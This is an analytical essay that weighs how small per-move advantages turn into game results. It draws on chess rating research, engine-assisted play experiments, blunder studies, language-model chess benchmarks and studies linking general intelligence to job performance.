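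### A ladder with cycles on its rungs

If a move's value depends on the opponent, there may not be a single ranking of players from weakest to strongest. Ann might usually beat Bob, Bob beat Carl, and Carl beat Ann, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy combine differences in overall skill with cycles of this kind. Highly skilled players beat much weaker ones, but among players of similar skill, style also matters. The cycles are most common at middle skill levels and become rarer towards the top and bottom, so a diagram with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width looks like a spinning top.

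To test this, they collected roughly 1,000 programs for each of several board games, including some that were trying to lose, and worked out how every program did against every other. They then found a mixture of programs that no single program could beat on average, and set its members aside as the top group. They repeated this with the remaining programs to get the next group, and so on. In a game without cycles, each group would contain one program, so large groups are a sign of cycles. The groups were largest among programs of middling strength.

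The nine games tested were StarCraft II, a computer strategy game, and small board games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. They did not include chess. The paper also proves that complex games contain enormous cycles, at least 2^1000 strategies long in full-sized Go. But the strategies in the proof identify themselves through coded early moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. Nobody plays this way, so we can learn little from the proof about people who are trying to win.

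*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) found the same shape in human chess, using a collection of more than a billion online games. Cycles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, reports a similar shape in over 10,000 human games.

The large number of games makes the chess result look like stronger evidence than it is. Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players by rating and treated each group as a single strategy, which averages out individual styles. Neighbouring groups are also almost evenly matched, so chance alone can make one appear to beat another and create a cycle. Where two groups had no games against each other, the researchers used Elo's prediction, which can never produce a cycle. That may have made the top and bottom of the rating range look more orderly than they are.

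Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, studied individual players instead, using 4.7 million online games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, their method found no cycles. StarCraft II looked less orderly, even with 200 meetings per pair. This is good evidence that cycles play no large part in strong players' chess. It can't rule out small ones, because even over 80 games without draws, chance typically shifts a pair's score by five or six percentage points.

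### When the gap is only 5%

Style matters most when the players are close in rating. Suppose, for illustration, that a good or bad matchup adds or subtracts 70 rating points. A player with a 400-point lead would then score between 87% and 94%, and would be the clear favourite either way. With a 70-point lead, the bottom of the claimed range, the same player would score between 50% and 69%.

A single rating can put two such players in the wrong order. Bertrand and colleagues prove that this can happen even when there are no cycles. In the following example of the kind they describe, each pair plays the same number of games and there are no draws.

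| Player | Score against Ann | Score against Bob | Score against Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Bob | 40% | – | 90% | 1.3 |
| Carl | 40% | 10% | – | 0.5 |

Ann beats both Bob and Carl more often than not. But Elo ratings fitted to these results put Bob about 25 points ahead of her, because he beats Carl so heavily. Bertrand and colleagues therefore give each player a second number, for how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Someone who scores 60% against one opponent, as in the claim, may have a favourable matchup and not be stronger in general.

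"Never worse" is therefore a demanding condition. The stronger player would have to choose at least as well as the opponent in every position that arises, including those from openings the opponent has studied and is trying to reach. Even in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, where the gap between the players is large, a tenth of the arrows point to the weaker player. The share is probably far higher between players separated by a net 5% of moves.

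This makes no difference in the tally model, but it greatly reduces the stronger player's score in the decisive-move model. Anyone measuring real players therefore has to record how often each one does better in positions from their own games, not only the difference between those two frequencies.

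## What happens when a player is given a few better moves?

Chess engines can be used to build a player that is exactly as good as its opponent on 38 moves and better on two, which no human player is. Daniel Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, built something close to this in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*. He wanted to know how much a cheater gains by secretly consulting an engine a few times per game. Because his cheater and opponent are otherwise equally strong, the experiment is also the closest direct test of the 5% claim.

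### One engine helping another

Keren had two copies of the chess engine Stockfish play each other, both set to an Elo rating of 1500, roughly the level of a solid club player. The helper was the same engine at its top setting, 3190, which is stronger than the world champion. It watched the game and could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own, but none of Black's. After each replacement, White's weak engine played on alone.

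The engine chooses moves with some deliberate randomness, so games can differ. Each average covers a million games, enough that luck typically shifts it by no more than 0.0005. Without help, White scores about 0.51, slightly more than half because White moves first. With help, the score depends greatly on how the helper chooses when to help.

| Moves replaced, at most | Random moments | Threshold rule | Forward-looking rule |
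|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | – |
| 5 | 0.585 | – | – |

These figures come from the revised paper, which the IEEE Conference on Games accepted for 2026. The best score with one replacement is 0.705 in this version, up from 0.67 in the January version. In the decisive-move model, this raises the estimate of how often a well-chosen move settles an even game from a third to about 40%.

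### Two random moves are worth about two percentage points

Two moves in a 40-move game are 5% of White's moves. Replacing two at random with better ones raises White's score from 0.51 to 0.533, a gain of about 16 rating points. The claim holds only if the score reaches at least 0.60, or 70 rating points. The tally model predicts 0.62.

Keren gives White's unaided score as 0.51 in the text but 0.515 in a table. By the table's figure, one superhuman move at a random point in the game would leave White slightly worse off, which is odd. The gains from further moves are safer to use because they don't depend on the starting figure. The second and third moves each add about two percentage points, and the fourth and fifth add a little less.

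The paper does not give the average length of the games, so "5%" is a guess. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* found the usual average of 40 moves per side in 4.78 million human games, mostly between strong players. Engine games tend to be longer, according to *Fragility of Chess positions* (Barthelemy, 2024), although those engines were playing at full strength. If Keren's games averaged 60 moves, 5% would be three replacements, and White would score 0.553. At 100 moves, it would be five replacements and a score of 0.585, still short of 60%. Some games also end before the helper has used all its replacements.

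### A replaced move is not always a better move

However, the claim is about better moves, and the helper often picks the move the weak player would have chosen anyway. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how well engines predict online players' moves. A version of Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, matched about 40% of the moves, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The strongest versions matched at most 46%. If Keren's two engines also agree about 40% of the time, replacing two moves per game changes only about 1.2 of them.

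Many of the remaining replacements make almost no difference. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (Chacoma and Billoni, 2024) measures the gap between the best and second-best moves in a position. In one of its examples, the engine scores its top three moves at +37, +37 and +35 centipawns, so it hardly matters which one White plays. In another position from the same game, White has a rook move that attacks the king and queen at once. That move scores +296, and the next best scores −411.

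In games from world and European championships, small gaps between the best move and the second best were far more common than large ones, and huge gaps were rare but not negligible. If the curve fitted to these gaps holds from 1 to 1,000 centipawns, the best move leads by less than 10 centipawns in about 60% of positions and by more than 100 in only about 12%.

A position can be dangerous even when the gap between the best and second-best moves is small, since there may be two good moves and thirty terrible ones. Nor does a weak player always need help when the gap is large. If the opponent has just captured a queen, recapturing may be the only good move, and almost everybody sees it. Chacoma and Billoni found that players at every level, including those rated below 1500, choose the best move more often when the gap is large.

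Keren's two random replacements supply fewer than two better moves, so comparing their score directly with the claim is unfair. If half of the replacements are real improvements, White needs four to get two better moves, which gives a score of 0.570, much closer to the claimed range but still below it. If only a quarter are real improvements, White needs eight. Keren stopped at five, but if the trend in his figures continued, eight would score roughly 0.62, which is inside the claimed range.

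Two better moves per game are therefore probably worth well under ten percentage points if even slight improvements count as "better", but the claim may be about right if only clear improvements count.

### Why good moves go to waste

Even a clearly better move may not affect the result if the game is already decided. Chacoma and Billoni found that the gap between the best two moves grows as a game goes on, but late in the game it starts to shrink for the losing player, because by then no move helps much.

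Other improvements disappear because the weak players keep making mistakes. White may win a knight with the helper's move and lose one ten moves later. An engine's score forecasts a game between two engines at full strength, so it doesn't allow for these mistakes. Keren therefore corrected the forecasts by comparing them with the results of his own games. A favourable forecast after five moves was a less reliable guide to the final result than the same forecast after 30, because the players had more time left to make mistakes.

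### One move at the right moment

Under the threshold rule, the helper samples ten moves that the weak engine might choose and ten of its own, then compares their average expected scores. It replaces the weak engine's move if its own average is higher by at least a set amount. With one replacement available, the best threshold was 0.205 points. With three, the threshold rose from 0.133 for the first replacement to 0.147 for the second and 0.193 for the third.

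With a fixed threshold, the helper may use its only move just before a much better chance. The forward-looking rule deals with this by estimating, from many earlier games, how large the biggest remaining gaps are likely to be. The helper then steps in only when it expects to gain more by acting now than by waiting.

One well-timed replacement brings White to 0.656 under the first rule and 0.705 under the second. Reaching the claimed 60 to 70% therefore takes one well-timed move per game, while the claim assumes two. Two well-timed moves go well beyond that range. One well-timed move is worth about 20 percentage points, roughly ten times as much as a typical randomly timed one, and a player who gets one does far better than a player who gets five at random.

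This is partly true by construction, because a helper that acts only when it expects to gain at least a fifth of a point will gain a lot when it acts. The more interesting result is that 1500-level games often offer such a chance, though many don't offer several. With an allowance of one replacement, the threshold rule gains an average of 0.146 points per game, which is less than the minimum expected gain of 0.205 for each replacement. If the forecasts were accurate, more than a quarter of games therefore offered no such chance. With an allowance of three, White used all three in only 44% of games.

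Barthelemy's work suggests when turning points arise. He gave each position a fragility score, which is high when the pieces under attack also link many others through attacks and defences. In about 20,000 games, nearly all by top players, the score typically peaked around move 16, after rising for about eight moves, and then took about 15 more to fall. Before the peak, neither side usually had much of an advantage by Stockfish's evaluation, and most of the large advantages came after it. This is weaker evidence of a turning point than it looks, because advantages tend to grow during any game, so an arbitrary split at move 16 would show some of the same pattern.

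Keren also tried to measure how much better the timing could be. Whenever the forward-looking rule chose a moment, he played the game a second time with the helper waiting for its next opportunity, and counted the better of the two results. In the January version, this added only 0.018 to the score. Taking the better of two results raises the score even when the timing makes no difference, so the rule probably misses little. When he replayed each game once for every possible moment and kept the best result, White scored 1.0. But with dozens of attempts at each game, White would usually win at least one by luck alone.

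### People with an engine's help

People would probably gain less from a few better moves than Keren's engines did, because people lose more of their advantages. Keren compared games in which White had reached an equally promising position at the same stage, and found that engines went on to score about 0.08 more than people. Subtracting 0.08 from the best result for one move, 0.71, gives 0.63, which is still within the claimed range. This correction is rough, because the difference was larger in better positions and later in the game.

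Two small experiments have given human players a few better moves. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon and his student Jordan von Hippel held an online tournament of 56 games between eight players rated roughly 1700 to 2300. Von Hippel writes in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* that the researchers told some players before a round that they would be cheating, then sent them Stockfish's best move at moments the researchers judged critical.

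The helped players' games improved, but only because of the engine's moves. They played worse than usual on their other moves, according to PedroPinhata in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*. Smerdon attributes this to distraction and some guilt. He accepts that a few good moves would be worth a lot if everything else stayed the same, but a person's other moves get worse when they know that help is coming.

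We can't determine from the tournament how much the help was worth. Players lost 1.5 points if an opponent correctly accused them, so they had a reason to turn down a move that looked too good. Their opponents also played worse when they suspected cheating, which would make the help look more valuable than it was. And over 56 games, luck alone typically moves an average score by about six percentage points.

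In the other experiment, 24 Spanish players rated 2100 to 2500 played two-game matches, with ten minutes each per game plus five seconds per move. One group had no help, another could use an engine throughout, and a third could ask for the best move and an evaluation three times per game (Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez, *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*). The players with unlimited help won every game but one, which they drew. Those with three consultations found them useful but didn't consider them a sizable advantage (Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García, *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)*).

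That is only an impression from a handful of players after two games each, so it is weak evidence against Keren's figure of 0.838 for three well-timed moves. Some of the players also saved their consultations until they were already in trouble.

Their complaints do point to a weakness in Keren's method. They often found the engine's move confusing because nobody told them what should come next, and they valued the evaluation more than the move. A strong move is often the first step of a plan. A stronger player would also find the second step, but Keren's helper leaves that to the weak engine. In this respect, his experiment probably understates how much a better move helps a player who understands it.

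### Other players, other edges

An engine set to 1500 is not the same as a person rated 1500. Stockfish's developers warn that ratings from different groups of opponents are hard to compare, and the engine may also make different mistakes than the person. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened Stockfish by limiting how far it could look ahead, it became worse at predicting the moves of almost all human players, including weak ones. Keren weakened his engine through its rating setting instead, but this may not produce the kinds of mistakes people make either.

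It is also unclear how the results would change for stronger players. Chacoma and Billoni found that decisive positions are rarer in elite games, and that from about the tenth move on, the eventual winners played the best move in more than 90% of these positions. A helper would therefore have less to add. But stronger players are also better at keeping an advantage, so each improvement might count for more.

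The largest difference from the claim is the kind of advantage. Keren's helper is rated 1,690 points above the player it helps, and it acts a few times per game. A player with a 100-point lead is slightly more likely to find a good move in a great many positions, rather than playing two superhuman moves and 38 ordinary ones, and most of the resulting improvements are probably smaller than the helper's. One could test this by having a copy of Stockfish set to 1600 play one set to 1500. If the settings are accurate, the stronger copy will score about 64%, close to the middle of the claimed range. The test would measure what share of its moves are better than those the weaker copy would play in the same positions, and whether that share is close to 5%.

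## How much do real players differ per move?

Among human players, too, a 100-point rating lead predicts an expected score of 64%, and a 150-point lead predicts 70%, so both fall within the claimed range. Researchers have used engines to grade millions of moves by players of known rating to see how small a difference in move quality produces these leads.

### Rating players by their moves

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, estimated playing strength from moves rather than game results. They collected tournament games in which both players' ratings were close to the same round number, such as 2400 or 2500, and used the engine Rybka 3 to score up to 50 possible moves in each position. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side led by more than three pawns. This left between 5,000 and about 25,000 decisions at each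 rating level.

Their method treats a player as someone who tends to choose better moves but does so unreliably. If the best move has probability p₀, a move that is worse by δ has probability

p = p₀^a, where a = e^((δ/s)^c)

The worse the move, the larger the exponent *a* and the smaller the probability. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, which determines p₀. Of the two numbers that describe the player, *s* is lower for players who notice smaller differences between moves, and *c* is higher for players who more reliably avoid bad ones. The researchers adjusted both until the predicted choices resembled those of real players at each level.

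Suppose a position has only two legal moves, and one is worse by a tenth of a pawn. With the values fitted to players rated 2500 (s = 0.093, c = 0.499), the formula predicts that a player will choose the better move 67.3% of the time. With the values for 2400 (s = 0.100, c = 0.492), the figure is 66.7%. If one move is worse by a full pawn, the figures are 91.2% and 90.1%. In both cases, the extra 100 rating points change the choice in about 1% of such positions or fewer.

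The method can recover players' ratings fairly well from a large sample of moves. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, applied a later version to players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship and got an estimate of 2175, give or take 35.

### Less than a hundredth of a pawn

Players of different strength reach different positions, so their average errors are hard to compare. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, Regan (2012) therefore used the fitted values for each level to predict errors on the same set of positions, taken from world championship events between 2005 and 2007. The table shows these predictions, along with how often players chose the engine's first choice in the games from 2006 to 2009 that Regan and Haworth studied.

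| Rating | Predicted average error per move, in centipawns | Moves matching the engine's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 5.7 | 56.3% |
| 2600 | 6.2 | 54.2% |
| 2500 | 6.9 | 53.1% |
| 2400 | 7.5 | 51.8% |
| 2300 | 8.4 | 50.3% |
| 2200 | 8.8 | 48.3% |

Players rated 2500 lose about 0.6 centipawns less per move than players rated 2400. Regan fitted a straight line to the predicted errors:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error in pawns

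By this rule, a lead of 100 points corresponds to 0.65 centipawns per move, and a lead of 150 to just under one centipawn. Over 40 moves, the smaller lead adds up to about a quarter of a pawn and the larger to 0.39 pawns.

The difference in how often players match the engine's move is just as small. In a 40-move game, a player rated 2500 finds the engine's first choice about 21.2 times and a player rated 2400 about 20.7 times. Even players rated 1600 match it on 42.9% of moves, only 13 percentage points less often than players rated 2700, who would almost never lose to them. The match rate also barely changed over time. For players rated 2400, Regan and Haworth found it was 51.7% in the late 1970s, 51.9% in the early 1990s and 51.8% in the late 2000s.

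One player can also choose a better move than the other when neither finds the engine's first choice, so the 1.3-point difference in match rate only approximates the per-move edge. If the two players find the engine's choice independently, both miss it on about 23% of turns, and the stronger player would need a net lead of about 16% on those turns for the total edge to reach 5%. If they tend to miss it in the same positions, a lead of 8% might be enough. Both leads are far larger than the 1.3-point difference in finding the best move, so the true edge behind a 100-point rating advantage is probably closer to 1 or 2% than to 5%.

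If so, the claim understates how much small differences matter in chess. In the tally model, an edge of 1.3% over 40 turns gives an expected score of only 53%, while players rated 100 points above their opponents score 64%. The model would give 64% only if a turn won by luck shifted the lead about a fifth as much as a turn won by a better move. That is plausible, because on many turns the reasonable moves are nearly equally good.

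### Does a quarter of a pawn explain the results?

Average error seems to account for only part of the stronger player's results. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used 10,317 tournament games to measure how many points players went on to score from positions with a given evaluation. A lead of 150 rating points made up for a disadvantage of 0.60 to 0.70 pawns on most engines' scales. The difference in average error over 40 moves is 0.39 pawns, a little over half of that.

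Some of the shortfall probably comes from the measurement. Regan's scale shrinks large errors, and his data leave out the opening moves. Rybka 3, the engine used to evaluate the moves, was also hardly stronger than the best players in the data. Regan and Haworth estimated its rating at roughly 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they used, so it would have missed some errors that stronger engines can detect.

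Expected score is a more direct measure than pawns. A player with a 100-point rating lead is expected to score 64%, which is 14 percentage points above an even result, or 0.35 points for each of 40 turns. Regan and colleagues found that at any given evaluation, human players score 2 to 3 percentage points less when it is their turn than when it is their opponent's. They attribute this to the player on the move having the first chance to blunder, and the effect is nearly absent in games between engines. An ordinary human move therefore loses 2 to 3 percentage points on average compared with good engine play, and a 100-point rating lead reduces that loss by roughly an eighth to a sixth.

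### Bigger errors in lopsided positions

Players make larger errors when one side is ahead. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, found that in high-level tournaments the average error is almost twice as large when the player to move is ahead by 0.51 to 0.60 pawns as when the position is nearly level. When the player is behind by the same amount, the average error is usually more than twice as large.

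Masters make larger errors on average when one side is ahead, but they probably don't play half as well whenever they are half a pawn up. The researchers suggest that people judge differences in proportion to the advantage already on the board, much as a shopper cares more about saving five dollars on a book than on a car. Another explanation is that players rationally take more risks in lopsided positions, where a given error lowers their expected score by less. In the 2014 paper, Regan and colleagues partly tested the risk explanation. A 150-point rating lead shifts the balance of a game by more than half a pawn, so if players were managing risk, the positions in which they play most carefully should shift too. Instead, the average error was lowest in level positions whether the opponent was stronger, weaker or equal. Engines show a much weaker version of the pattern, and almost none when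 they are ahead.

For this reason, Regan's scale gives errors less weight when one side is ahead. Losing 20 centipawns from a level position counts as 18, but losing 20 from a two-pawn lead counts as 7. Without such a correction, average centipawn loss would partly measure how lopsided a player's games were.

### Danger matters more than skill on a single move

An engine's score is an estimate, but tablebases list the exact result of perfect play for every position with up to six pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used tablebases to identify blunders, which they defined as moves that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They excluded positions that were already lost, because no move could make the result worse.

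These endgames came from about 200 million games on the Free Internet Chess Server, an amateur site, and about one million international tournament games between top players. They contain 24.6 million decisions by amateurs, who had three minutes each per game, and 880,000 by top players.

To measure a position's difficulty, they divided the number of blunders available by the number of legal moves. If 12 of 20 legal moves are blunders, the position has a "blunder potential" of 0.6, which is the chance that a player choosing at random would blunder. Real players do much better than chance. A simple formula roughly fits how often they blunder at a blunder potential of β:

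blunder rate = β / (k − (k − 1)β)

*k* is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. In a position where half the moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. Where 70% are blunders, both rates more than double, to 13% and 2.3%.

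Among the amateurs, this increase of 0.2 in blunder potential mattered more than 600 rating points. At every level of blunder potential, players rated 1200 blundered less often than players rated 1800 did in positions where it was 0.2 higher. Similarly, players rated 2700 in tournament games blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than online players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict individual blunders, using a sample in which half of the moves were blunders, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based only on the two players' ratings were right 55% of the time, while those based on measures of the position's difficulty were right 75% of the time. Adding the ratings to the difficulty measures did not improve the predictions.

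Ratings barely predict whether a player will blunder on a particular move, but a 600-point lead predicts an expected score of 97% for the game. Both can be true because both players face dangerous positions, while the difference in skill favours the same player on every move. Suppose one player blunders on 4% of moves and the other on 8%. Over 40 moves, they average 1.6 and 3.2 blunders. If the player with fewer blunders wins, and equal numbers mean a draw, the first player scores about 77%.

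The study covers only simple endgames, which many games never reach, and the amateurs played very fast. In his 2025 slides, Regan estimated that play with three minutes each plus two seconds per move is about 575 rating points worse than slow tournament chess. Difficulty also varies so much between positions that it easily hides the effect of skill. Anderson and colleagues compared players facing the same position, for 25 positions with over 500 blunders each, and found that ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and nobody has explained why.

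In slower tournament games, too, the quality of a player's moves depends heavily on the position. In Regan's data from the senior championship, the moves that players rated 2000 to 2200 made within ten seconds were as good as those of a player rated 3235. When the same players thought for 10 to 15 minutes, their moves were as good as those of a player rated 1235. This 2,000-point difference presumably arose because they played obvious moves quickly and stopped to think when they were in trouble, not because thinking longer made them play worse.

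### How many moves does it take to see a small lead?

Because positions differ so much in difficulty, measuring a small difference between players takes many moves. Alexander Alekhine, who won the 1927 world championship match, made 1,035 moves in it that Regan could use. From these, Regan estimated his rating at 2812, plus or minus about 113 points. Even a whole championship match therefore contains too few moves to detect a 100-point lead reliably.

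The drift-diffusion rating system, which adjusts ratings based on the quality of each move, has the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues tested it on players with at least 100 rated games each, from a set of about 10 million online games played in January 2019. When a player's strength was clearly rising or falling, the system adjusted the rating in the right direction 53% of the time on average, barely better than a coin flip. It reached new rating levels only about 0.28 games before the ordinary Elo system.

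The adjustments were almost uncorrelated with a player's rating change in the next game (0.002), and only weakly correlated with the change over two or more games (about 0.03). However, the larger adjustments were more often correct, so about 74% of the total correction went in the right direction. Move quality contains information about a player's strength, but a single game provides very little of it.

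### Small gains in Go, large gains among language models

Gwern Branwen's stronger version of the claim rests on a Go result from 2016. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. They then tested versions of AlphaGo with more and less accurate networks against the version that had competed in matches, and found that small gains in accuracy produced large gains in strength.

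This resembles Regan and Haworth's match rates, where a 100-point lead goes with about one extra match in every 80 moves. But AlphaGo used its network to decide which continuations to examine, rather than simply playing the move the network predicted, and ran it on many imagined positions before each real move. A small improvement in the network could therefore help many times within a single turn, and the final moves may have improved by much more than the predictions did.

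Language models differ by much more per move. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play against an opponent that moved at random. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points.

| Model | Blunders | Moves matching the engine's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.3% | 4.1% |
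| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| o4-mini, medium reasoning effort | 4.2% | 19.5% |

With low effort, o4-mini scored 73%. GPT-4.1-mini, like the other models without a separate reasoning stage, scored 50% or less. The model that blundered less again had better results, but the two blunder rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the comparison doesn't show how much a small advantage improves results.

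A large drop in blunders does not always bring many more points. When Kolasani and colleagues gave o4-mini a list of the game's earlier moves, its blunder rate fell by 9.6 percentage points, but its score rose by only 3.4. Each score comes from just 30 games, so luck could explain the small rise. An opponent that moves at random also seldom punishes a blunder, and some models lost games by failing to give their moves in the required form. When they put the position and the legal moves directly in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, o4-mini's score rose to 97%.

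### What else do stronger players do better?

The link between average error and rating does not show how much one better move helps. A player rated 2500 differs from one rated 2400 in many ways besides average error, and any of them could contribute to the higher rating. Keren's experiment avoids this problem by changing the moves directly, though the changes are far larger than the difference in play between players 100 points apart.

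One such difference is how hard players make the game for their opponents, as Fischer may have done. Average error also depends on how tactically complicated a game is, so Regan and colleagues warn in their study of performances that this average does not indicate skill by itself. Regan still lists a related weakness of his method, which may give too much credit for accuracy and too little for the problems a player sets.

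At a tournament in Montreal in 1979, Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first with 12 points out of 18. Karpov was rated 2705 and Tal 2615, but an estimate based on their moves puts Karpov's level of play at 2625 and Tal's at 2730. The margins of error are 155 and 185 points, so Tal may not have played better. Even if we knew that one of them had played more accurately, we could not have inferred from that who scored more.

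Stronger players are also better at turning an advantage into a win. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* compared games between players rated in the 2600s with games between players rated in the 1600s. In both groups, the points scored from a position rose with the engine's evaluation along an S-shaped curve. The curve was about 60% steeper for the stronger group, so an advantage of a tenth of a pawn in a nearly equal position was worth about 60% more to them. The points gained from the same improvement in a move can therefore depend on who plays the rest of the game.

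### The ceiling near perfect play

As players approach perfection, they have fewer errors left to avoid, and more of their games end in draws. In Berg's data, evenly matched players draw up to 55% of their games. If the starting position is a draw, two perfect players would draw every game.

Draws limit how large a rating lead any player can have. A perfect player never loses from a drawn starting position, so an opponent can score only by drawing. If the opponent draws 80% of the games and loses the rest, the perfect player scores 20 + 40 = 60%. The Elo formula converts that score into the largest possible rating lead over that opponent.

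| Games the opponent draws | Perfect player's score | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 798 points |
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
| 80% | 60% | 70 points |
| 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| 98% | 51% | 7 points |

Regan's straight-line rule gives a player with no errors a rating of 3571, and he uses the first case to check it. If a player rated 2800, such as Vladimir Kramnik, could draw one game in 50 against perfect play, the perfect player's rating could be at most about 3600, which agrees well with the rule. The rate of one draw in 50 is an assumption, since nobody has played a perfect opponent from the starting position.

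The best engines may be close to this limit. Regan lists ratings of 3544 for Stockfish 16, 3531 for Torch and 3529 for Komodo Dragon. These can't be compared directly with 3571, because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other, not people. The differences between the engines' ratings are more informative. With its 15-point lead, Stockfish would be expected to score 52% against Komodo Dragon.

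If a player can draw more than 80% of games against perfect play from the normal starting position, no opponent can score 60% against that player from there.

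## Do small differences add up outside chess?

Outside chess, no engine grades people's decisions, so the evidence that small advantages add up has to come from averages over many people. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen argues that solving slightly larger problems can bring much greater rewards, and that even slightly greater rewards can have large consequences in the long run. This is a reply to sceptics who assume the opposite on both points and expect AI to have little effect. For example, a horse that finishes a fraction of a second ahead takes the prize. Intelligence has little to do with any one day's decisions, but its effects nearly always point the same way, so over a lifetime they accumulate while good and bad luck cancel out.

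This argument has three premises. The same side must have the edge in most decisions, and later decisions must not undo earlier gains. Luck must also be either small compared with the edge or independent enough from one decision to the next to cancel out.

### Averaging, multiplying and taking the whole prize

Branwen's examples involve several different mechanisms. One is averaging, as in the tally model, where an outcome is the sum of many decisions. The edge on each decision stays the same, while luck largely cancels out.

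When results multiply, each one scales the next, so the advantage grows. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about a third more money after 30 years. But luck can still put that investor behind a rival who averages 7%. If luck typically shifts the gap between their returns by ten percentage points a year, the better investor is ahead 54% of the time after one year and about 71% of the time after 30.

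Winner-take-all rewards change only what a win is worth. Suppose one sprinter averages 10.0 seconds over 100 metres and another averages 10.1. The faster one wins 76% of races if each runner's times typically vary by a tenth of a second, and 56% if they vary by half a second. Giving the whole prize to the winner leaves both percentages the same, but it makes the 1% difference in speed worth a great deal when it decides the race.

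| Branwen's example | Mechanism | What a small edge changes |
|---|---|---|
| A race won by a fraction of a second | Winner-take-all | Who gets the prize, if luck is small |
| An investor who earns 1% more a year | Multiplying | Final wealth |
| Intelligence over a lifetime | Averaging | How reliably ability shows in the total |
| Scientific output as motivation × intelligence × creativity | Multiplying | Output, if several factors improve |
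| A shipping company that plans 1–2% more efficiently | None of the three | Profit, because margins are thin |

The shipping company benefits because its profit is a small difference between two large numbers. If it has revenue of 100 and costs of 97, cutting costs by 1% raises its profit from 3 to almost 4.

### How a weak influence could show up over a lifetime

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence, or *g*. In *Why g Matters*, Gottfredson (1997) describes it as essentially the ability to deal with complexity, and argues that it gives a larger advantage on more complex tasks. In *g, Jobs, and Life* (2001), she compares life to a long intelligence test. No single question measures intelligence well, because each answer also depends on something particular to that question. Over many questions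 these other influences cancel out, while the small effect of intelligence on each answer adds up. She suggests that its effects on everyday decisions may add up in the same way.

A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. If ability has a correlation of *r* with the result of each decision, and everything else that affects the result is fresh luck each time, its correlation with the total of *N* decisions is

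R = r√N / √(1 + (N − 1)r²)

The middle column of the table uses this formula with *r* = 0.05, a correlation too weak to notice in a single decision. The last column adds other influences that also persist from one decision to the next, such as health, character or family money. Together, these influences have a correlation of 0.10 with each decision and none with ability.

| Decisions | Everything else is fresh luck | Other influences also persist |
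|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

Averaging therefore removes luck but not lasting influences other than intelligence, so the correlation in the last column never rises above 0.45, however many decisions a person makes. Chess players also differ in lasting ways, such as stamina, but a rating includes all of these, whereas an intelligence test measures only one of the things that help a person succeed.

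### How strong is the link with job performance?

Researchers have compared workers' scores on mental ability tests with measures of their job performance, often supervisors' ratings. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) reflects what was long the standard view, that mental ability predicts performance within an occupation better than experience or any other trait does. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between mental ability and job performance at 0.51.

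Newer estimates are much lower. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that the links between hiring tests and performance are considerably weaker than researchers had thought. They put the figure for mental ability at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a figure of 0.22.

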